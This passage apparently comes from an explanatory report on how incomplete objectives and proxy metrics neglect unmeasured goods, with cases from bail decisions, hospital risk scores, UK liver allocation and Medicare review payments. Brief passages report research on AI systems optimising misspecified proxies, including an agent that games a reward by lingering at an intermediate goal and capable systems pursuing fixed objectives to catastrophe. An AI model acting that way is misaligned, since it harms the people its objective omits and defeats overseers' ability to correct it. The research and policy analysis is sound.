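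With square roots, the loss can't exceed 1.31, because a fast service with no explanation is still worth 3.16. Logarithms describe a good that nothing else can replace. If $V = \ln x + \ln y$, the even split is worth 3.22. Leaving six minutes for explanation reduces the value to about $-0.01$, leaving 3.6 seconds reduces it to $-4.61$, and it falls without limit as $y$ approaches zero. The two-hour minimum now limits an otherwise unlimited loss to 0.45.

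### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives general conditions under which an incomplete objective leads to unlimited loss. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the system's proxy covers only $J < L$ of them. Utility, the value people place on a state of the world, rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum, and a shared constraint limits how high the attributes can be at the same time. The system raises its proxy towards the highest value it can reach.

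"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four scores, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the proxy covers only revenue and quality of engagement, the system raises each of these to 7.07 and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. Before anyone optimised it, a feed in simple date order, with plenty of diversity and well-being, could easily have been worth more than that.

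Their first theorem says that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. This may be tolerable if the minimum is. The main theorem concerns how bad things can get. It requires utility, the constraint and the proxy to be continuous and to rise with each attribute they cover. It also has a condition on the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least $u$:

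$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

This set has to be compact, which means closed and bounded, for every $u$. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, you reach something either impossible or bad. When the condition holds, optimising any proxy that omits something will eventually bring utility down to any given level, however low, provided that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. The theorem also includes the converse, that if the condition fails, this guarantee of harm does not hold for some incomplete proxy.

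The proof starts by fixing the lowest utility you would tolerate. Compactness guarantees that one of the tolerable states has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, slightly reducing an omitted attribute frees resources to increase a measured one, which raises the proxy score. So the highest possible score lies outside the tolerable states, and a system that gets close enough to that score must have left them.

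That argument holds only while more can be taken from the omitted attribute, so the attribute's minimum matters. In the square-root example, explanation can't go below zero hours, so the loss is capped. In the logarithmic example, the attributes can be defined as $\ln x$ and $\ln y$, which have no lower limit, and the theorem applies in full. The content feed is a milder case than the theorem describes, because with a sum of squares, pushing an omitted attribute below zero gains nothing. Before leaving a good out of an objective, an organisation should ask how far that good could fall.

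### Holding goods fixed or changing the proxy

One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to make the system leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it found it. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. But this can prevent useful trades. If the office that spends two hours on speed and eight on explanation froze explanation at eight, it could not improve anything, because all ten hours are already in use. Freezing works when there are idle or wasted resources to use. It also requires the system to protect a long list of goods that nobody has written down, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult. A minimum is a looser version of this remedy, because it allows trades up to a limit.

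The other remedy is for people to inspect the results regularly and replace the proxy or switch the system off. This guarantees nothing if the system might be wasteful, because before anyone looked it could destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain in its score. In that worst case, the best policy is to switch it off immediately. The guarantee therefore requires an efficient system, which takes from omitted goods only to supply measured ones. People can then choose as the proxy whichever attributes currently yield the most utility per unit of resource, and utility is certain to rise at first. When the office has two hours of speed, an extra hour is worth about 0.35 if it goes to speed and 0.18 if it goes to explanation. A speed target therefore helps until the split is even, when the office should drop it.

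Combining the remedies gives the best results. At each step, people name the most and least valuable attributes at the margin, hold all the others fixed, and let the system trade off those two. If utility has diminishing returns and the constraint is suitably shaped, repeating this leads to the best possible state.

All of this requires people who can see every good, know how much each one matters, and act before the system has moved far. The model limits what the objective can contain but not what the overseers know. Institutions often know less than those overseers. For example, a benefits office that doesn't record whether claimants understood its letters can't tell when to switch targets.

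### Judging decisions by one outcome

An omitted good can also mislead researchers who compare a system with the people it might replace. Kleinberg and colleagues called this omitted payoff bias in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which compared New York City judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions of whether defendants would fail to appear in court. If a judge also cares about violent crime, racial equity or a defendant's family, a comparison based only on missed court dates will make the judge look worse than they are.

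Let $p$ be the chance that a released defendant misses court, $H$ the harm if that happens, and $Z$ the harm that jail would do to the defendant and others. Detention is justified when

$$pH > Z$$

If $Z$ is the same for everyone, ranking defendants by $p$ is enough. But suppose $Z$ varies, $H = 100$, and the jail has one place. Defendant A has a 20% risk and $Z = 10$. Defendant B has a 25% risk but is the only carer for three children, so $Z = 30$. Detaining A prevents more expected harm than it causes ($20 - 10 = 10$), while detaining B causes more than it prevents ($25 - 30 = -5$). A judge who jails A and releases B has decided well, but an evaluation based only on $p$ would classify the decision as a mistake.

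Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their algorithm could cut missed appearances and crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without an increase in either. They then checked for payoffs that the algorithm's objective omitted. The gains held for other kinds of crime, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve them while reducing racial disparities. These checks make it much less likely that the result came from ignoring something judges cared about, but they can only cover payoffs that appear in the data. Court records seldom include, for example, who looks after a defendant's children.

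A similar problem affects the choice between two models. The data teams in the previous section set a firm minimum for AUC, the usual measure of how well a model ranks cases. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that choosing a model or a threshold by predictive accuracy alone can produce a worse service, because accuracy leaves out how many people the service can see and who responds to an alert.

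In one of their examples, a service has 20 places for 100 people, whose benefit from being seen is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each person has a 10% chance of asking for a place, and a reminder raises this to 60%. If more than 20 people ask, the service fills its places at random. The algorithm ranks everyone perfectly, so the only decision is how many of the highest-ranked people to remind. Working through their figures gives these totals:

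| People reminded | Expected requests | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 9.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| 30 | 25 | 14.2 |
| 40 | 30 | 14.0 |

Reminding 20 people fills the service exactly, but reminding 30 is slightly better because the extra requests from people with high need displace some from people who would have come anyway. With 40 reminders, too many of the extra requests come from people with less need, so even a perfect ranking isn't enough to determine how many people to remind.

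The differences here are small, but Chan and colleagues found larger ones in a simulation based on records from eight New York hospitals that were considering a sepsis alert. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit of the best threshold. A model with an AUC of 0.806 outperformed one with 0.826 by up to 22.8%, measured by how many patients who needed treatment started it within the shift. AUC averages over every possible threshold, whereas a hospital will use only some of them. These are the largest gaps in a simulation, so a typical hospital would gain less.

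### When an organisation adopts the metric as its aim

The discussion so far assumes that somebody still knows what the objective left out. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how that knowledge can disappear. In value capture, a person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer a simpler version of those values, usually a number, and it comes to dominate their decisions even though they haven't adapted it to their own situation.

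Capture differs from responding to an incentive. American law schools used to have distinct missions, such as serving poor local communities. When a magazine began to rank them, many schools dropped those missions because a lower rank meant fewer donations and applicants. Nguyen points out that their staff may have kept their old values and given in to pressure. Many prospective students, however, seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake. Nguyen's clearest example involving organisations is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee that produced it warned at length that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the warning and became intensely concerned with their rank, although no reward depended on it.

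An organisation can be captured by a metric while its mission statement stays the same. Nguyen calls this application capture. For example, a university still says that it values understanding, but judges its success by counting citations. Controlled use of a proxy, also Nguyen's term, looks similar from day to day, but the organisation regularly asks whether the number still serves the larger aim, and changes or abandons it if not.

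In Nguyen's view, a better metric wouldn't remove the problem, because large organisations need numbers that mean the same thing to people who have never met. The English once measured land in hides, a hide being the amount needed to support a family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could judge its size. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can add acres up, but the total doesn't show how many families the land will feed. The uniformity that makes a metric useful to headquarters also prevents a school or clinic from adjusting it to local needs.

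Nguyen's argument is philosophical and relies on other people's fieldwork, so it can't show how often organisations are captured. But there is a small example at CarCorp, the sales-lead business in the previous section, where an analyst looked back on the failed project without mentioning the quality of leads. Capture also undermines the remedy of updating the proxy, because that depends on overseers noticing that things are getting worse, and overseers who judge the results by the proxy will see steady improvement.

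Software can go wrong in a comparable way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 theoretical paper, studies an agent that must pass through an intermediate goal to reach a final one. It shows that if the reward gives even slight credit for the intermediate goal itself, the agent may do best by staying there for ever, because it can collect that small reward at every step, while the large final reward comes rarely.

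### The case for narrow metrics

A narrow objective is often a sensible choice. If goods rise together, improving one helps the others, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula this is a reason to reward the measured task more strongly. For example, an office that answers letters promptly may receive fewer anxious phone calls, which leaves staff more time to explain things. The goods may stop rising together once the easy improvements have run out, so an organisation has to keep checking whether they still do.

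Weak optimisation is also often harmless, as moving the first few hours to speed was. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reached a similar conclusion about very capable AI systems that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, the objective leads to catastrophe only if the system is extraordinarily competent, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount even produces valuable results. Their example is software that manages an electricity grid, which would need considerable skill to get a single change accepted, let alone cause serious damage.

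How hard an institution can safely optimise a measure also depends on the measure's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the gap between measure and goal follows a normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare, hard selection on the measure does little harm. When extreme errors are more common than extreme successes, the options with the highest scores are mostly those with the largest errors, and among them a higher score goes with a worse result. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines a benign case, in which the measure stops distinguishing between the top options but all of them are excellent.

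Most formulas that institutions use are weak optimisers on their own. A rule that sorts 10,000 patients once a year doesn't search for loopholes, but the staff and vendors whose targets or payments depend on it may. The people and the software together can therefore optimise much harder than the software alone.

Narrow metrics also limit arbitrary power, since an official with unlimited discretion can take even a claimant's accent into account. American bail rules can forbid judges to detain people for refusing to admit guilt, deliberately excluding a consideration to protect the defendant. Nguyen grants that numbers let people with little shared background understand and compare one another's work, which also lets outsiders audit decisions. People can also criticise a written objective for what it omits, whereas an official's private priorities are much harder to discover.

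People who decide without a formula neglect goods too. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges in New York City to estimate how risky white and Black defendants were on average, and found that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between the two groups came from the judges' decisions, not differences in risk. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News reported in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Estimates like Rambachan's are open to omitted payoff bias, because a judge who appears to misjudge risk may be giving weight to something else.

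## Clinical scores: spending and short-term survival in place of need and benefit

Many American health systems choose patients for extra care by ranking them by expected spending, as the fictional hospital did. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used commercial scores. The paper cites industry estimates that tools of this type score about 200 million people a year in the United States.

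### A score that predicts bills

A large academic hospital used the score to help choose patients for its care-management programme, which gives people with complicated illnesses a team of nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The software predicted what a patient's care would cost in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs. It did not use race. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

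Obermeyer and colleagues obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, along with the patients' subsequent bills and medical records. They compared Black and white patients with equal scores, which were supposed to mean equal need. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function.

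The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap. They repeatedly replaced a white patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (The paper's abstract calls this the percentage of Black patients who receive help, but it is the percentage of selected patients who are Black.) The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody could know in advance, so 46.5% measures the size of the gap and isn't a forecast of what a better score would achieve.

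### How unequal access lowers a score

Of two equally ill patients, the one who sees doctors less often has smaller bills and so gets a lower label. From these labels, the software learns to predict lower bills for patients whose claims from the previous year show certain patterns, such as few specialist visits. New patients with such records therefore get lower scores, even though the software isn't given their race. They have to become sicker than patients with better access to care before their scores reach the threshold.

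The hospital's records fit this account. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less when the particular illnesses were also the same. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination as causes, but their data do not show how much each contributes.

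Two obvious checks would have missed the problem. Because Black patients were sicker overall, their average spending was higher than white patients', at $8,442 against $7,540. Checking predicted against actual spending would also have shown little wrong, since the score was about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

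### Changing the label

To test the label itself, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same hospital's data by the same method, changing only the outcome. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. For each model, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

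| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models are fairly similar by the usual measures, and a data team could defend any of them. But the Black share of the selected group varies nearly twofold depending on the choice of label.

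The doctors who reviewed patients below the automatic threshold corrected the score only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and selecting the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Working with the researchers, the developer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758. The often-quoted 84% reduction in bias is this drop in excess conditions on a test dataset. It doesn't measure how many people got a nurse or whether their health improved.

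Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too, because they are recorded only if someone diagnoses them. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about diabetes. A model trained on whether a doctor has ever told people they have the disease will underestimate risk in groups that seldom see a doctor. Using results from a blood test given to everyone avoids the problem. Chronic conditions probably still understate the needs of people with poor access to care, though by less than cost does.

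There appears to be no public account of whether the new label reached the commercial product. Wyden (2024), then chairman of the US Senate's finance committee, identified Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, as the developer. In October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate, or to stop using it. Government Technology reported UnitedHealth's reply that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost". That was true, but the complaint was that the model predicted cost instead of need. Optum called the study's conclusion misleading, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2019).

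More than four years later, Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told the same committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many developers still sold predictions of cost as predictions of "health needs". He proposed that public programmes pay for a tool only if its developer states exactly what it predicts and has the accuracy of that prediction checked on independent data. He disclosed that he had co-founded a company that offers such checks for free.

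### Need is not benefit

Even with a perfect measure of need, the hospital would not have known whom to enrol. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. They also describe care-management programmes as widely considered effective.

A few months later, Finkelstein and colleagues published *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020), a randomised trial of a well-known programme in Camden, New Jersey. The programme sent nurses, social workers and community health workers to people with several chronic conditions who had just been in hospital for at least the second time in six months. The researchers assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to ordinary care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme's patients and 61.7% of the others had returned to hospital.

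The programme's patients improved by about as much as the control group. All of them had been in hospital in the six months before they joined, and only 62% were in the six months after. Without the control group, that fall of 38 percentage points would have made the programme look very successful. A share-of-savings contract like the one in the first section would have paid the vendor for this natural recovery.

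If the purpose is to keep people out of hospital, the target should have been the reduction in admissions that the programme causes for each patient, or $E[Y(0) - Y(1) \mid X]$ in the notation of the first section. Neither cost nor the number of chronic conditions measures this.

Estimating the effect for each type of patient takes far more data than estimating risk. With 400 patients in each group, the trial's margin of error was about 7 percentage points. For a type that made up a quarter of the patients, with 100 in each group, it would be about 13 points, so even a substantial benefit could have gone unnoticed. An organisation with more eligible patients than places could assign some places by lottery and collect this evidence year after year.

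The trial tested one programme, on patients who had been in hospital more often than most patients on a typical insurer's list. Measuring readmission also leaves out pain, loneliness and how well a person manages at home, any of which the visits may have improved. The trial still shows that a health system can't infer patients' benefit from their need, but given these limits it doesn't show that care management is useless.

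Institutions that choose benefit as the target must still decide how to measure it. Coots and colleagues discuss a model that ranks people for lung-cancer scans by the years of life a scan would add. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, partly for social reasons such as income and where they live, so such a model may count their gains as smaller. Britain's system for allocating donated livers has a similar problem with age.

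### Five years of survival

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the old system, in which a donated liver went to a transplant centre in the donor's region and the centre offered it to patients according to estimated need. In a simulation summarised in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, ranking patients nationally by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, adopted this approach in March 2018 for most livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria.

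The Transplant Benefit Score is a statistical formula that uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. NHS Blood and Transplant defines benefit as the patient's expected survival with a particular liver minus their expected survival without a transplant. However, the formula counts survival only over the next five years, a choice that *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* criticises. In outline,

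$$\text{benefit} = \int_0^5 \big(S_1(t) - S_0(t)\big)\,dt$$

where $S_1(t)$ is the chance of being alive in $t$ years with the liver, and $S_0(t)$ is the chance without it. Nobody can gain more than five years, however long they might live. Invented figures for two patients show the effect:

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years alive in the next five, no transplant | 3.5 | 2.0 |
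| Expected years alive in the next five, with transplant | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Benefit over five years | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Expected remaining life, no transplant | 6 | 2.5 |
| Expected remaining life, with transplant | 36 | 14.5 |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 30 | 12 |

The younger patient is likely to survive longer while waiting, which lowers their calculated benefit, and the formula excludes most of what they would gain because it comes after the fifth year. A short horizon does have a statistical advantage, because longer-range predictions are less reliable.

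Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill". The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the scheme had redirected livers from younger to older patients. It also reported that the scheme had equalised death rates across the age range and reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list.

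Given that last finding, whether the scheme is unfair to the young depends on what fairness means. It brought the age groups closer to an equal chance of surviving the wait, but the young have a strong complaint if fairness means an equal wait or the most years of life from each liver. Real gains may also differ less by age than my invented table suggests. In *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, which does not use the British score, transplants added 4.9 years for patients aged 18–29, 6.4 for those aged 30–49, 6.3 for those aged 50–69 and 3.7 for those over 70. But that study also counts years only up to a fixed, though later, point, so it still leaves out some of the gains of the youngest.

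Patients with liver cancer often have livers that still work fairly well, so they may gain less from a transplant in the near term than patients in liver failure. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* used American data to argue that they should therefore get lower priority, because the same liver would usually add more life for someone else. The argument depends on the formula estimating their survival correctly. By 2020, the scheme's monitoring committee was worried about the number of livers offered to cancer patients, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper on updating the score's 2014 models. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) challenged the formula's output and argued that clinicians and patients need to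 be able to understand the basis of its decisions.

NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. Early evidence supports the second claim. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. Later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 10–11% of adults in the years before the scheme died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. But surgeons also performed fewer transplants from deceased donors, down from 1,017 in the year before the scheme to an average of about 880 a year afterwards, a period that includes the pandemic. With fewer livers to allocate, even a better ranking might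 not have reduced deaths.

NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the score twice. It updated the models' estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it removed the effect of whether a patient was in hospital. Neither change lengthened the five-year horizon. A formal review followed, with draft recommendations in September 2025. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asked for the weight given to age to be reconsidered, the calculation to be independently reviewed, and quality of life to be considered in the decision. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts, can cause years of itching and exhaustion, and a score that counts only survival gives no weight to relieving them. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) shows that in November 2025 its statisticians were still examining what effects the review's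 recommendations would have.

### Testing for the wrong target

Amanda Coston's *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, from January 2026, offers a test that could help a health system find one kind of these faults before patients do. The analyst names at least one outcome that the score should predict and one that it should not, such as race or a different illness. The test recalibrates the score separately for each outcome to make its probabilities as accurate as possible, then compares the errors. The score passes if the errors are reliably larger for the outcome it should not predict. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

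Coston applied the test to models from education and criminal justice, but not to a clinical score. The main example is a model that uses American law-school applicants' admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race. For 91% of applicants, it predicted race with a smaller error than any permitted outcome. A version trained to hide race also failed. For COMPAS, a score American courts use to predict reoffending, the test did not show that it predicted re-arrest better than it predicted being under 25. For race, COMPAS narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025.

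The test has a weakness that matters for medicine. Its error measure, log loss, is smaller when one outcome is much more common than the other, even if the score is uninformative. In the law-school data, 93% of applicants were white. Random scores, once recalibrated, would give everyone a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Their average loss would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so they would seem to predict race better. Coston presents recalibration as a correction for differences like this, but the correction is only partial. The conclusion about race still holds, because the model's AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades.

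The same weakness could let a useless score pass in a hospital. If 3% of patients have the highest need and 12% are Black, a score made of random numbers would have an average loss of 0.13 for need and 0.37 for race. Comparing each loss with the loss from guessing that outcome would avoid this problem.

The analyst also has to suspect the right fault. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, the average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile of the cost score and the average white patient at the 50th, so the score hardly predicted race. It would probably have passed a test with race as the forbidden outcome. To catch the fault, the analyst would have had to name cost as the forbidden outcome and illness as the permitted one.

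## Insurance review: objectives built on predicted stays and avoided spending

Even when a model predicts well, an organisation can neglect something important because of the targets it gives its staff or the way it pays a vendor. Insurers employ people to decide whether treatments meet their rules, and these reviewers' targets can matter more than the software they use.

### A predicted stay as a staff target

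After a stroke or a broken hip, many older Americans spend weeks in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit. Some have Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or over or have disabilities. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages this kind of care for insurers. Its nH Predict tool estimates how many days a patient will stay by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of about six million earlier patients.

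In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth's managers had told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. If that limit applied to each patient, someone predicted to stay 20 days would have to leave within five hours of the predicted time.

In a hypothetical group of ten patients, each has a predicted stay of 20 days. Five need 15 days and five need 25, but nothing in their records distinguishes them, so 20 is the best estimate anyone could make. A case manager who ends every stay on day 20 meets the target exactly and sends five people home five days early. The target also makes the model look more accurate, because every stay now ends when the model predicted. If naviHealth trains a later model on those stays, that model will learn from the insurer's own cut-offs, which is the decision dependency described in the first section.

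The reported target is separate from the refusal rates for care after a hospital stay that the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published in October 2024. UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The rate roughly doubled, but these figures can't show how much nH Predict contributed or how many refusals were wrong. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, does attribute substantially higher refusal rates to insurers' algorithms.

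The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict to override doctors and that the tool was wrong 90% of the time. The families say 90% is the share of challenged refusals that were later reversed. Few patients challenge a refusal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than most, so the figure is a poor estimate of the tool's error rate.

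UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. It describes nH Predict as a guide for planning care, and says that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Even if the tool decides nothing, a 1% target would put pressure on case managers. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The ruling did not settle whether the allegations were true.

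### How Medicare pays for a refusal

How vendors are paid is easier to examine in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, because the rules are public. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including spinal injections for back pain and implants that stimulate nerves with electricity.

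WISeR introduces prior authorisation for these services, meaning a doctor asks for approval before treating the patient. Private insurers do this routinely, but traditional Medicare rarely has. A doctor can skip the request, but the review then happens after the treatment and before Medicare pays. In each state, one technology company handles the reviews with the help of artificial intelligence. Software can approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review every refusal.

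Medicare reimburses its ordinary claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The WISeR companies instead receive a share of the spending they prevent, which makes preventing spending their objective, whatever their software predicts.

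CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the calculation. For each refusal that qualifies,

$$\text{payment} = B \times (1 - d) \times 0.25 \times q$$

$B$ is the regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare has recently paid in the area for a visit that includes the service, adjusted to current prices and excluding the patient's share. The discount, $d$, is the proportion of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025. CMS deducts it because Medicare was already saving that money before the pilot. The payment rate is 25% everywhere.

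The last term, $q$, is the quality multiplier, which depends on the company's quality score for the quarter. A score of 85% or more gives a multiplier of 100%, a score from 60% to 84% gives 95%, and anything lower gives 90%.

Suppose a company refuses a nerve stimulator. KFF found that Medicare paid an average of $17,200 for a visit involving one in 2024, and we can use this national figure in place of the regional benchmark. CMS's guide doesn't give values for the discount, so the 10% here is an assumption.

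| Step | Value used | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Regional benchmark | $17,200 (national average) | $17,200 |
| Discount | 10% (assumed) | $15,480 |
| Payment rate | 25% | $3,870 |
| Quality multiplier, best score | 100% | $3,870 |
| Quality multiplier, middle score | 95% | $3,677 |
| Quality multiplier, worst score | 90% | $3,483 |
| After a successful appeal | payment withheld or taken back | $0 |

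The company earns nothing for approving the same request, so it gains at least $3,483 by refusing. The best quality score is worth only $387 more per refusal than the worst.

The multiplier applies to every payment in the quarter, so a low score can be expensive in total, but a company can still earn more by wrongly refusing patients. Suppose a company makes 1,000 correct refusals like this one and has a top score, which earns it $3.87 million. It then refuses another 200 patients who did meet Medicare's rules, and the errors push its score into the lowest band. If all the refusals stand, it earns $4.18 million. It earns more than it would have without the wrongful refusals as long as more than 111 of them stand. Once its score is below 60%, further errors don't reduce the multiplier.

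CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists other safeguards. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot. The company also has a reason to get the first decision right, because it bears the cost of every review, including any number of resubmissions, and CMS pays it only once per patient for a given service. But if another round of review cost $300 (an invented figure), wrongful refusals worth $3,870 each would still be profitable unless doctors got more than 92% of them reversed.

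### Getting a refusal reversed

The company loses its payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the company approves the treatment. After 120 days, CMS treats a resubmitted request as new. As the guide is written, the company could then approve the treatment and still keep its payment for the earlier refusal, even though the spending was only delayed.

An appeal is harder than a resubmission. The doctor has to provide the treatment despite the refusal, submit a claim that Medicare will deny, and then contest the denial. For a $17,200 implant, that is a large risk for a clinic or patient. If the patient goes without the treatment, there is no claim to appeal and the company keeps its money. The rule on appeals therefore protects people who have already had the treatment, but gives much less protection to those who have not.

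A company can also be paid as much for refusing a request because the paperwork is inadequate as for refusing it because the treatment is unsuitable. This can happen when the doctor has supplied the basic details needed to calculate a payment but never sends the missing medical notes. CMS counts the whole benchmark as averted spending, without subtracting the cost of any treatment the patient receives instead.

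### What the payment covers

CMS names only accuracy and timeliness in its account of the quality adjustment. GAO notes that CMS also promised measures of doctors' and patients' experience when it announced the pilot, and CMS has since said it may add more measures to the payment.

| What patients or clinics need | Effect on the company's payment |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions | Audits affect the quality score, and refusals reversed in time or on appeal earn nothing |
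| Quick decisions | Turnaround times affect the quality score |
| Needed treatment that a doctor decides not to request | None |
| Relief from pain during the wait | None, except through turnaround times |
| Clinic staff's time | None |
| Patients' time and travel | None |

In the multitask model described earlier, rewarding one measured task is risky when it competes with unmeasured ones. A reviewer who spends an hour helping a clinic complete its request has less time for other files, and the help may lead to an approval when the company would have been paid only for a refusal. CMS does require the companies to explain refusals, suggest alternatives and train doctors' staff. Such rules can protect an unrewarded task if someone enforces them.

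Turnaround time also measures only part of a patient's wait. CMS expects a decision within three days of the company receiving a request. Suppose the company refuses on day 3, the clinic takes ten days to find more records, the company refuses again three days later, and the clinic takes another ten days to submit a third request, which the company approves in three days. The patient has waited 29 days, although every decision was on time. Requests that go through Medicare's ordinary contractors can take even longer, because the companies' time limit doesn't include the time contractors take to forward requests to them.

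*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes a burden on patients that no version of the score would measure. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, used to drive two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for a spinal injection. In February 2026 he arrived and learned that he needed approval first. He had to return about a month later, so one injection took ten hours of driving. His clinic then asked him to come in again to fill out a form, and he hasn't gone.

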